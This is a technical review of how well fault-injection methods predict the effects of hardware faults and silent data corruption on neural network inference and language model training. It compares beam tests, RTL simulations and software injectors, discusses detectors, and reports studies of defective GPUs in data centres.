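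They counted an error as critical if it changed which objects the network detected or how it classified them. They injected 2,000 faults of each of four kinds for each number format:

- a single flipped bit in the result of one instruction
- a random number in place of the result of one instruction
- random numbers in place of the results of all 32 threads in a warp
- zeroes in place of the results of all 32 threads in a warp

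The last two came from earlier RTL simulations, in which one fault in a shared circuit, such as the warp scheduler, could corrupt the results of a whole warp.

Random numbers had much worse effects than single bit flips or zeroes. With 32-bit numbers, the vulnerability factor was 2.9 per cent for single bit flips and 4.0 per cent for zeroes across a warp. Random numbers caused critical errors in 39.0 per cent of cases for one instruction and 50.1 per cent for a warp.

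According to the study's abstract, the misdetection rate in the beam was 8.66 times the rate from single-bit injection. In the results section, however, 8.66 is the ratio between a mixture of all four kinds of fault and single bit flips alone, for 32-bit numbers. The ratio for 16-bit numbers was 3.53. The mixture's rate was close to the beam's in both formats, so single-bit injection did produce a much lower misdetection rate than the beam. These ratios reflect how serious the errors were, not how often the GPU failed per hour.

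The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers injected the same number of each of the four kinds of fault, so the mixture apparently weights them equally, but nothing shows that real neutrons produce them in equal numbers. The error rates for the individual kinds range from about 3 to 50 per cent, so a different mixture could match almost any rate in between. The researchers also injected faults only into images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the injected error rates. This affects the comparison between kinds of fault less, because the researchers used the same images for all of them.

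The shape of the errors is more convincing evidence. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also ran plain matrix multiplications in the beam and examined which elements of the result were wrong. In most cases, one particle had corrupted several elements, often in a rectangle. Single-bit injections always corrupted exactly one element, so no choice of weights could make them match the beam results. Faults injected across a warp produced rectangles 95 to 99 per cent of the time in ordinary GPU arithmetic and 69 to 95 per cent of the time with tensor cores.

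The single-bit model is even less suitable when ECC is on. When the researchers turned on ECC for YOLOv1, an older network, the share of its silent errors that were critical rose from 8 to 61 per cent. ECC corrects many faults in registers and caches, which tend to corrupt one element or one line of a matrix, but not faults in the scheduler, which can corrupt a whole block.

### Newer beam tests, including transformers

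In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) exposed Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, with a total dose equivalent to 104 million years of natural exposure on Earth. The faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output, not single bits. The researchers used these measurements to build a software injector, TPU-FI, whose predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the rates measured under radiation, on average. For a measured rate of 10 failures per billion hours, a prediction with that error would be about 6 or 17.

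This is good agreement for a fast software tool, and it covers the failure rate itself. But the researchers tuned the injector with beam data from TPUs, so the result does not show how well the method would predict failures on a chip without beam data.

The 2026 study includes networks built on attention, the central operation of transformers, and reports that the path a fault takes through them depends on the input. Other researchers have tested vision transformers, which classify images. For example, *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combines more than 70 hours of neutron-beam tests with over 600 hours of software simulation, for 12 models on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. The beam data helped identify which faults were likely to reach the output, and the researchers then designed a protection that corrected 90.7 per cent of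 critical failures.

*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) measured failure rates for six vision transformers on a small, low-power TPU. The transformer layers had the highest error rate, but errors were more likely to change the classification when they occurred in the patch embedding, the first stage, which turns pieces of the image into lists of numbers. The test lasted 266 hours. The study equates this to 258 billion years of natural exposure, but its neutron counts give 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years. The results are a useful target for fault injectors, but the study doesn't compare them with injected faults.

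Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues combined neutron and proton beams with hardware simulation and software injection to trace wrong predictions on TPUs back to particular hardware faults (*The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, 2026). Google also put a TPU in a proton beam while it ran a transformer (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025), but that test was meant to find out whether the chip could work in orbit, not to check a fault injector.

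### Does the level of injection change design decisions?

An inaccurate failure rate may not matter if engineers only want to know which of two designs is better. Schirmeier and Breddemann (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison*, trace this argument to a 2013 study of processors by Hyungmin Cho and colleagues, who compared injection into flip-flops with injection into registers and program variables. The results from registers and program variables were wrong by a factor of up to 45, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The group still held that accuracy is "not necessarily a requirement" as long as the injections lead to the right design decisions.

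Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, give an example where they lead to the wrong one. They took two programs, *sha*, which computes a digital fingerprint of a file, and *smooth*, which smooths an image, and added a protection that duplicates instructions and encodes the data to reveal errors. They then measured the share of faults that caused a crash or silent corruption, at three levels of a simulated Arm processor:

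| Where the faults start | *sha* | *sha*, protected | *smooth* | *smooth*, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program instructions | 87.4% | 26.3% | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| Registers and memory visible to programs | 73.0% | 19.2% | 62.5% | 18.4% |
| The processor's caches, registers and queues | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The first two methods show a large improvement from the protection, but the most detailed one shows that it made matters worse. The protected programs took 2.1 and 2.5 times as long to run, which left their data exposed in the caches for longer and caused more crashes. The protection also didn't cover the operating system, which accounted for 19.5 per cent of *sha*'s running time.

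The true effect is worse than the table shows, because a longer run also gives faults more time to occur. For *sha*, the figure rises from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent and the run takes 2.1 times as long, so each run is about 2.7 times as likely to fail. The result for *smooth* is almost the same. These figures leave out faults that the protection detected, on the assumption that the system could run the program again.

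Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos also criticise the 2013 study for leaving out caches, register files and buffers on the assumption that they were protected. These structures contain a large share of the bits that radiation can flip, and many commercial processors leave some of them unprotected.

*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* compares two levels of fault injection on three neural networks that classify images, each with three software protections that limit extreme values. One campaign used PyTorch to flip bits in weights and layer outputs. The other held bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units of a real GPU. The PyTorch campaign took about 3 hours and the GPU campaign about 96, but they ran on different machines.

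The protections ranked differently when faults were injected in PyTorch than when they were injected on the GPU. In PyTorch, no more than 10 per cent of faults changed the network's predictions, compared with up to 31 per cent on the GPU. No PyTorch faults caused a crash, while up to 47.5 per cent of GPU register faults in one network, MobileNetV2, ended in a crash or hang. On another network, ResNet18, the protections had almost no effect in PyTorch, but two of them increased the share of harmful faults on the GPU.

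To make the comparison fairer, the researchers then measured how often each stuck bit changed a value and flipped bits in PyTorch at a similar rate. Accuracy still depended on where the errors occurred. The unprotected ResNet18 kept 67 per cent accuracy with faults in the GPU's arithmetic units, 74 per cent with flips in layer outputs and only 31 per cent with flips in weights.

The study gives stronger evidence that rankings can change than that any particular protection is best. It names one protection as best for MobileNetV2 in its results and another in its conclusion. It also lists different fault-free accuracies for the same protected networks at the two levels, so something besides the injection method may have changed. The researchers had no beam or RTL results to show which ranking was right.

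### When a simple model is good enough

Simple fault models are repeatable, available before a chip exists, and not tied to one design. Measured error patterns apply to a particular chip, and Tung and colleagues do not identify the GPU they simulated. The share of single-bit errors was three times as high on LEON3 as on IVM, so a sophisticated model built for the wrong chip could also give misleading results.

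Schirmeier and Breddemann provide the best evidence that simple fault models can rank designs correctly. They injected faults into an Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor without caches, while it ran each of 18 programs. They used faults in its 20,956 gates as the reference for judging faults in its flip-flops and registers, and made 20,000 injections per program with each method.

Comparing the percentages from register injection put 18 of the 153 possible pairs of programs in the wrong order, including 11 of the 28 pairs of sorting programs. When the researchers multiplied each percentage by the size of the fault space to estimate the number of failures, and compared those estimates instead, only three pairs were in the wrong order. Only one of the three was a pair of sorting programs, and those two were almost equally good.

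The percentages should differ between levels. Most gates do little harm if they give a wrong output for one clock cycle, while the registers hold data that the program is likely to use. Register injection therefore inflates the percentage for nearly every program. If it inflated every program's percentage equally, the ranking would stay the same.

In practice, the distortion varies between programs. Injecting faults into flip-flops instead of gates reduced the estimated number of failures by a factor of 7.6 for one program and 21.2 for another, so two programs whose true failure counts differ by less than a factor of about 2.8 could swap ranks. Most pairs in this test differed by much more, partly because the longest program ran for about 1,100 times as many cycles as the shortest. A program's run time is the same at every level of injection, so large differences in run time make the methods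 more likely to rank programs in the same order. Comparing two versions of a neural network with similar run times would be a much harder test.

The choice of simple model also matters. One version of register injection flips a bit just as the program writes to the register. Researchers generally considered it a good imitation of faults inside a processor, but it still put 22 pairs in the wrong order after the correction, and it completely reversed the ranking of four programs used to test a protection scheme.

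Correcting for run time would not have prevented the mistake that Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos describe. In measurements at the level of program instructions, the protection reduced the vulnerability of the program *sha* by a factor of 3.3 but made the program run 2.1 times as long. Corrected for the longer run time, those measurements would still show about 37 per cent fewer failures than without protection, whereas the detailed simulation implies 2.7 times as many. The processor in that study had caches and an operating system, and the protection changed how the program used them.

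The evidence supports using simple fault models to compare programs on the same small processor, provided that the differences are large and the comparison allows for run time and memory. These models also suit faults that really are flipped bits in stored data, such as weights in memory without ECC, because the software reuses the wrong weight just as the chip would and so reproduces much of the error's spread to other values. The evidence is against using them to predict absolute failure rates or the balance between crashes and silent errors, and it gives little support for using them to choose between software protections on a GPU.

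Studies of language models need the same care. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* flips bits in instruction registers, much like the experiments that understated critical errors in YOLOv3. Its finding that flips in the top exponent bit are far more dangerous than flips in the low-order bits is probably reliable, because the difference is very large and the comparison uses the same program on the same GPU. Its overall rates of crashes and silent corruption are less certain, because they also depend on how often real faults change each bit and how many values each fault changes at once.

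## What does fault injection show about the training of models?

Most faults injected during training have little effect on the quality of the finished model, but a minority ruin the run or make the model worse without any warning. There is less evidence than for inference because each sample requires a training run. When Sun and colleagues injected faults into language models answering questions, each run took little more than a second of GPU time on average. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues needed about 11,500 hours for 7,664 training runs of two small language models, an average of an hour and a half each.

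### How an error outlasts the step that caused it

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes a batch of examples and computes the loss, its measure of error. In the backward pass, each layer does two matrix multiplications, one to compute the gradients for its weights and one to compute the gradients for its inputs, which the layer before it needs. The optimiser then uses the weight gradients to update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so an error that changes them carries over, whereas a one-off error during inference is gone once the answer is finished because inference doesn't change the weights.

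The optimiser also carries errors forward. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, stores two running averages for each weight w. After the first few steps, it works like this, where g is the new gradient and η sets the size of the steps:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The average m, called momentum, smooths the gradient. Dividing by √v keeps updates similar in size across all weights, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

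Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.999, and a weight's gradient is normally about 1, but a fault makes it a million for one step. The average v jumps to about a billion and m to about 100,000, so the weight changes by only about three times the normal amount. Momentum keeps moving the weight in the same direction for a few dozen steps, about as far in total as 32 normal updates would. The weight then almost stops moving, because √v is still about 30,000 times too large. Since v shrinks by only 0.1 per cent per step, updates take about 20,000 steps to return to normal size.

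Most large training runs limit this damage with gradient clipping, which scales all the gradients down by the same factor if their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a threshold. Clipping shrinks the correct gradients along with the faulty one, so the network learns very little from that step.

### Delayed failures

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) found long-lasting damage of this kind in a campaign of more than 2.9 million training experiments. It estimated that a million RTL experiments on one small image classifier would take 46,000 years on eight processor threads. The study therefore extended FIdelity, the hybrid method that combines analysis of a chip's design with software injection, from inference to training. It applied the method to NVDLA, an open-source NVIDIA accelerator, and checked the software model against 40,000 RTL simulations. About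 11,000 of the simulated faults reached the layer's output, and for each of them the software model corrupted the same elements as the RTL simulation.

The campaign took more than 490,000 node-hours, or about ten minutes per experiment. It covered image classifiers, an object detector, a translation network and a network with a built-in memory, each trained on eight devices. Every experiment flipped one bit in one storage cell for one clock cycle. Depending on the network, 82.3 to 90.3 per cent of the runs ended with roughly normal accuracy. Some of the others produced an infinity or NaN within two steps. The rest had one of four outcomes that He had not seen reported before:

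| Outcome | What happens after the fault |
|---|---|
| SlowDegrade | Training accuracy falls over 10 to 100 steps, then stays low |
| SharpSlowDegrade | The same, but with a sudden drop at the moment of the fault |
| SharpDegrade | Training accuracy drops suddenly and stays low |
| LowTestAccuracy | Training accuracy looks normal, but accuracy on test data falls |

The two slow outcomes come from the optimiser's running averages. He found that these outcomes occurred only when a fault had made the averages enormous, sometimes as large as 10¹⁹. Recovery could take from 10,000 to 100 million steps, so many networks would never recover in practice. LowTestAccuracy comes from normalisation layers that store a running average of the variance and use it only in testing. Most language models use normalisation layers without such an average, so this outcome is unlikely to affect them.

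Engineers later observed SlowDegrade in data centres and traced it to faulty hardware. This is good evidence that the injected faults produced a realistic kind of failure, but it doesn't show that they produced it as often as real faults do.

He also injected 102,800 permanent stuck-at faults into three of the networks. Of these, 4.8 to 6.7 per cent did serious harm, compared with 9.7 to 17.7 per cent of the one-off bit flips. The stuck-at campaign covered only 14 per cent of the chip's wires, all of them carrying data, and left out the control logic, so the lower rate does not show that permanent faults are safer. In the bit-flip campaign, control cells caused more than half of the bad outcomes, though they make up less than a tenth of the storage cells.

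### Intermittent faults in matrix multiplication

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied faults that come and go during pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They trained LLaMA-architecture models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU. Their injector flips a bit in the input register of a tensor-core multiplication and restores the register afterwards. Only the chosen instruction reads the wrong input, but the resulting error spreads through the calculation as it would on a faulty chip.

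Each 32-bit register holds two BF16 numbers. In runs of 1,000 steps with the smallest model, flips in the sign and mantissa bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flips in some middle exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the highest exponent bits produced NaNs.

Faults in the forward pass rarely raised the final loss. Some caused a brief spike, and others made attention scores as large as 10²⁰. Faults in the backward pass did much more damage because they corrupted the gradients directly. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

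Gradient clipping handles an infinite norm badly. The program multiplies the gradients by the threshold divided by the norm, and an infinite norm makes this factor zero. If the individual gradients are still finite, they all become zero, and the optimiser updates the weights using only its old momentum. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient could make v infinite and permanently freeze the affected weights.

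The damage depended on how often the fault occurred. These are average losses over ten random seeds (different starting weights), all with the same type of fault:

| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 means about one fault in a run of 1,000 steps. The second row therefore shows that a single fault of this type usually has no visible effect, but it is not evidence that a model can withstand such faults for months.

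### LLM-PRISM

Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent faults, including those that appear only intermittently. They first simulated stuck-at faults in the RTL of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. They used data from real training and injected more faults into units that take up more of the chip. The simulations produced more than 6,000 error signatures, records of which values and bits a fault corrupts. For example, a fault in a tensor core flipped the same bit in small square patches of a matrix, while a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row.

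They then reproduced the silent errors in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. Seven parameters describe each fault:

| Parameter | What it sets | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which GPU is faulty | Fixed |
| Fault checkpoint | The step at which the fault begins | Fixed |
| Error rate | The probability that it corrupts a given step | Fixed |
| Layer | Which layer it affects | Varies |
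| Training phase | Whether it corrupts layer outputs, input gradients or weight gradients | Varies |
| Fault density | How many values in a block it corrupts | Varies |
| Bit-flip profile | Which bits it flips, and how many | Varies |

The last four vary because a defect stays in one place on the chip while different parts of the calculation pass through it. The researchers also report results for each training phase separately, so they must have held the phase constant in some runs.

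Each run trained GPT-2 from scratch on 16 H100s, with either 124 or 355 million parameters. The researchers counted a model as changed if its final perplexity differed by more than 1 per cent from the fault-free value of 28.54, since healthy runs varied by up to that much. A run counted as crashed if it gave no valid perplexity. The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
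|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | about 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | about 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | about 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These shares depend on the mix of error rates the researchers chose, so they do not give the probability that a real defect will spoil a training run.

At fault rates from 0.001 to 0.01, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from the fault-free value. Damage appeared at rates of 0.05 and above, but it was very uneven. For FP16 with a fault in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, which is almost normal, but the 95th percentile was 192.4.

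Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient number format and FP16 as the least, because the perplexity of FP8 models varied least. But that comparison leaves out crashed runs, and FP8 runs crashed most often. An operator who can restart from a saved copy might still prefer a crash to a silently damaged model.

The study attributes the crashes in BF16 and FP8 to their narrower range of values. This cannot be right for BF16, which has a much wider range than FP16. More likely, flipping the top exponent bit produces a far larger number in BF16 than in FP16, so the calculation soon overflows.

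Faults that began at step 2,571 did more damage than those that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that a model is more sensitive early in training, but an earlier fault also has more steps in which to act. If the three starting points are a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the run, as their spacing suggests, the earliest fault was active three times as long as the latest.

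At the same fault rates, faults in layer outputs and input gradients caused the most crashes, about 60 per cent, while faults in weight gradients did little harm. The researchers credit momentum, which smooths the gradients, and the averaging of gradients across the 16 GPUs. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because in this form of training an error in a layer's output also reaches the shared weights through that GPU's gradients, which are averaged with those from the other 15. The difference may be that a wrong layer output or input gradient corrupts many weight gradients in other layers, while a wrong weight gradient affects only its own weight.

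Altenbernd and colleagues, by contrast, found the forward pass much less sensitive than the backward pass. The two studies injected different errors, one into single multiplications and the other into blocks of finished results, so it isn't clear that either ranking holds generally. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the location of an error within the forward pass matters. It compared the largest rise in loss during training with the rise that remained at the end. Errors in the queries and keys, the values a transformer uses to decide which tokens to attend to, caused only a small immediate rise but the largest lasting one. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger spikes that faded.

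### What NaN checks miss

Mixed-precision training programs multiply the loss by a factor, called the loss scale, to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. When the loss becomes infinite or NaN, they commonly skip the update and halve the loss scale. Tyagi and colleagues compared training with and without this check. With it, many FP16 runs that would have crashed spiked and recovered instead. But if NaNs are frequent, the program skips so many steps that the model hardly learns.

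The check also misses any error that stays finite. Tyagi and colleagues describe "silent degradation", in which the loss settles above its normal level without any NaNs, and "gradual drift", in which the loss looks normal while the weights move steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Even with the check on, some FP16 models finished with a much higher perplexity than normal.

Different weights can work equally well, so drift alone doesn't prove that a model is worse. The researchers therefore tested some of the larger BF16 models on two language tasks. Models that had drifted or recovered from spikes scored worse than fault-free ones, even though their perplexity was close to normal. These lower scores are more worrying than the drift itself, but they come from one model size, one number format and two tasks.

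### Detecting the fault and repeating the step

Altenbernd and colleagues watch the optimiser's updates instead of the loss. At each step, their detector calculates the typical size of the update in each group of weights and takes the largest, R. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average change during the early part of training, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm. With the chosen setting of α = 0.05, a rise of 1 in the norm means that ΔR must exceed 20 times its average to trigger an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, twice the average is enough. If the norm falls, ΔG counts as zero and the formula never gives an alarm. The detector also flags any step with an infinite or NaN norm. After an alarm, the program recomputes the step.

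To test this, they trained each model for 10,000 steps with a fault beginning about every 100 steps and lasting one to five steps:

| Model | Random seeds | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The detector slowed training by about 1 per cent. This result is impressive, but the test favoured the detector because the researchers chose the two backward operations where faults did most damage and switched the injector off during recomputation. A real defect may still be active when the same GPU repeats the step.

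In another test, by Xia and colleagues, the detector gave only partial protection. They made 813 injections over 814 steps, each flipping four bits in either 10 or 100,000 values. They also tested LLMFT, a detector from Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, which learns to recognise faults from training statistics. The results for a model with the Llama 3.2-1B design were:

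| Protection | Rise in final loss, 10 values | Rise in final loss, 100,000 values | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training diverged | – |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 12.1% |
| LLMFT | 0.0168 | 0.0943 | 13.5% |
| TrainSDC | about 0 | 0.0006 | 1.65% |

The detector from Altenbernd and colleagues worked better on the larger errors, probably because these errors changed the updates more. Its overhead may have been higher here partly because the training steps were shorter and the detector does a fixed amount of work per step. LLMFT may have been at a disadvantage because Xia and colleagues connected it to their models through their own adapter, without retraining it.

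TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice, checks the size of other values, and multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass. This makes the gradients larger, so more of their exponent bits are already 1, and flipping such a bit shrinks the gradient instead of making it enormous. The multiplication alone cut the rise in loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003 when 10 values were wrong. But the injector chose bits at random. Real faults may affect the exponent less often, as Tung and colleagues found in gate-level simulations, so the benefit on real hardware could be smaller.

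He and colleagues proposed a check with much lower overhead, which slowed training by no more than 0.025 per cent. It compares the optimiser's averages with a fixed limit and repeats the last two training steps if the averages exceed it. The limit is 20 standard deviations, on the assumption that gradients follow a bell curve. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language models can become extreme without any fault, so the check might raise false alarms.

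### Cost and validity

With a fixed budget, researchers can do many short runs or a few long ones. Tyagi and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues did more than 300,000 runs in over 5,000 hours, injecting transient faults into the forward pass, the gradients and the optimiser's stored values. The runs averaged about a minute each, which is long enough to see immediate failures but probably not those that develop slowly.

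*LLM-PRISM* uses longer runs, so it has fewer samples per setting. The study varies two model sizes, three number formats, three starting points, three training phases and at least five error rates. If the researchers divided the 7,664 runs evenly, each combination had fewer than 30, and the crash rate in any one of them could be off by almost 20 percentage points. The broad comparisons are much more reliable because they pool hundreds or thousands of runs.

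Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, that their conclusions hold only if the simulated errors and rates match real defects, and that they tested only one way of dividing the work between GPUs. The simulated errors may not match real defects. The injector favours single-bit flips, although these were a minority of the bit-flip errors that Tung and colleagues found. It also appears to corrupt just one block of one layer in each affected step, even at a rate of 1.0. A permanently stuck wire could corrupt every layer that uses it, as in He's permanent-fault experiments, so *LLM-PRISM* may underestimate the harm from the worst defects.

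### From a few GPUs to thousands

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, but these experiments used 1 to 16. He argues that the number of devices makes little difference. With more devices, averaging dilutes a faulty gradient further, but training also takes fewer steps, which leaves less time to recover. He did not test whether these effects cancel out.

Averaging gradients across GPUs helps only with moderate errors. If one of 16,000 GPUs produces a gradient of 10³⁸ instead of 0.5, the average is still about 10³⁴. A single NaN makes the average NaN, regardless of the other values. One faulty GPU could therefore waste a step for the entire cluster. Altenbernd and colleagues warn of this, though they trained on only one GPU.

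Very large models also don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split individual layers across several. A wrong activation can then pass to other GPUs before any averaging takes place. Tyagi and colleagues leave this case for future work.

Another difference is the number of faults. Tyagi and colleagues allow only one faulty GPU per run, which is reasonable for 16 GPUs but less so for thousands running for several months. Suppose ten GPUs each corrupt 1 per cent of steps. According to the results of *LLM-PRISM*, one such GPU would be harmless, but all ten together would affect nearly 10 per cent of steps, which is above the rate at which damage appeared.

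The effect of model size on this harm is also unclear. In the runs by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults raised the loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 in models of increasing size, but the largest model was run with only three seeds and a different mix of flipped bits. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* gives some reason for caution about generalizing across model sizes, because one naturally faulty machine trained a smaller model without error but produced NaNs with a larger one.

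The findings about mechanisms are the safest to extend to large clusters. Optimisers of the same kind will store a corrupted gradient in the same way, and a NaN check will still miss finite errors. The measured thresholds transfer much less well. A fault rate of 1 per cent was harmless for GPT-2 over roughly 10,000 steps on 16 GPUs, but that does not establish a safe rate for a model a thousand times larger.

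## What do faulty chips in service show that injection campaigns miss?

Faulty GPUs in data centres tend to have lasting defects that corrupt only certain calculations, do so irregularly, and often appear only after months of use. Most injection campaigns instead insert random, unrelated faults into otherwise sound hardware. The best evidence on real defects comes from two studies published in July 2026 by ByteDance engineers and university partners. Wenxin Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted results in ByteDance's clusters (*SDCs in the Wild*). Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of language model training and counted the faults (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). ByteDance uses the two groups' detection systems together, so the studies may share some GPUs.

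### Faults that appear with age

ByteDance tests new GPUs before deployment, but Zheng and colleagues report that these tests caught only 25 per cent of the confirmed cases of silent corruption. Another 25 per cent were found in the first two months of service, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, the errors usually became more frequent. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

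The dates alone are weaker evidence of ageing than they seem. If cases in the last group were spread evenly over months six to twelve, about 12.5 per cent of all cases appeared each month at first, then 2.5 per cent, then 6.7 per cent. This pattern would fit a mixture of early failures and later wear. But the study doesn't report how many GPUs of each age were in service, so we can't calculate a failure rate per GPU from these shares.

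Individual GPUs that got worse are better evidence, and there are similar reports from other fleets. In July 2025 Meta described devices that began to fail its computation checks only after months of use. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that some of their defective machines had been healthy before being used for any training.

Injection campaigns normally fix a fault's severity at the start. Tyagi and colleagues, for example, kept each fault's error rate constant throughout a training run and saw damage only when the fault affected at least 5 per cent of steps. A real defect could start well below that level and rise above it during a run of several months.

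### Errors that depend on the calculation

Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in several number formats on four of the defective GPUs. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the formats most used for training, on their tensor cores. Three gave wrong results in FP32 on the GPU's ordinary cores, and three did in FP64, which uses 64 bits per number. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to settle this, and Lei and colleagues traced one of the faults they studied to a BF16 matrix unit.

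Across all 23 GPUs, only four of the first detected errors occurred in ordinary matrix multiplication. Others occurred in attention, in normalisation, and in scatter operations, which write values to chosen places in memory. An injection campaign that corrupts only matrix multiplications would miss many of these cases.

Some faults also depended on the input values. One GPU multiplied FP32 matrices wrongly only when the inputs lay within certain ranges, while two others went wrong across every range tested. The errors ranged in size from less than 0.001 on one GPU to thousands on another. Lei and colleagues rescaled the two input matrices of a multiplication that sometimes failed, and they too found errors only within certain ranges.

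Even the right input didn't always produce an error. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run gave a different loss. They then ran the faulty matrix multiplication by itself 920,000 times and saw three different wrong results. They report an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but three wrong results in 920,000 runs is a rate of at least 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per run, over 1,600 times higher. Their figure may be a rate per output value, since each run produces many values, but they don't give the denominator. Without it, the figure can't be compared with the failure probabilities from injection campaigns.

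Zheng and colleagues define their error rate as the share of replays of the same workload that produce a wrong result. It ranged from 100 per cent on some GPUs to 10⁻⁶ per cent, or one replay in 100 million, on the least error-prone. If each replay took a millisecond, a tester would wait about 28 hours, on average, to see one error from that GPU, even with an input that can trigger the error.

One would expect this behaviour from a circuit path that has become slightly too slow. But the studies didn't trace the faults to individual paths, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

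### Signs that monitoring does not catch

Zheng and colleagues found that the number of errors reported by error-correcting codes (ECC) in defective GPUs was unrelated to the silent errors. This is unsurprising for faults in arithmetic circuits, which ECC doesn't cover. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock frequencies, status registers and performance counters also looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

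Lei and colleagues found one fault that ECC should have caught. A GPU saved a 32-bit value in its main memory during the forward pass, and one bit had changed when the GPU read the value back in the backward pass. ECC normally repairs a single flipped bit, but it neither repaired nor reported this one. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC protection had failed. Researchers who leave memory faults out of an injection campaign because the GPU has ECC are therefore relying on protection that usually, but not always, works.

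Another of their GPUs produced a pattern much like those in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues. In an output matrix of 768 by 2,048 values, the errors recurred at regular intervals in both directions, mostly as four wrong values in a row. Lei and colleagues added an instruction that reads which execution unit is doing the work, and every error came from unit 94. Its matrix circuits gave wrong answers for inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled correctly. This GPU shows that such repeating patterns occur in real hardware, though a single case cannot confirm the simulated percentages.

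### Training models on defective machines

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each defective server and on a healthy one at the same time. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so two healthy servers would give identical results to the last bit, and any difference had to come from the defect. In some experiments, they also overwrote the defective server's results with the correct ones after each part of a layer, to measure new errors separately from the effects of old ones.

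Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in that test. On the worst, 2.9 per cent of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong, while on others errors were so rare that they appeared only in parts of the backward pass. Errors often came in bursts separated by long periods of correct work. On two servers they were most frequent in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a training run puts a heavier load on the system.

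During pretraining, the errors changed the gradients by at most 5.1 per cent, and every loss curve looked the same as the healthy server's. The weights still drifted away from those of the healthy run. On one server, the two sets of weights were identical until about step 450, then diverged quickly.

Fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns a specific task, was less predictable. One defective server trained a model to normal accuracy on two sets of questions, about mathematics and elementary science, but the model it trained on a third set, CosmosQA, got every question wrong. The loss had jumped near the end of that run, too late for the model to recover. Models on other servers recovered from similar jumps that occurred mid-run. The result for a single defective machine can thus depend on the task and the timing of the jump, and an average over many injected faults would hide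 how much.

In later work, Amazon researchers pretrained models on 12 defective servers and varied the training settings. At a moderate learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the worst final loss was only 0.17 per cent above the healthy server's. At ten times that rate, five servers did significantly worse, and on one the training diverged. But when training at the high rate started from a model that a healthy server had already trained for 2,000 steps, the worst loss was 0.05 per cent above the healthy server's. An injection campaign that used just one of the gentler settings could have classed these defects as harmless.

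These experiments exaggerate the damage because the defective server did all the work, whereas in a large cluster it would be one among thousands. The sample also excludes defects that stress tests miss, because every server in it had failed such tests. According to Zheng and colleagues, those missed defects are the majority.

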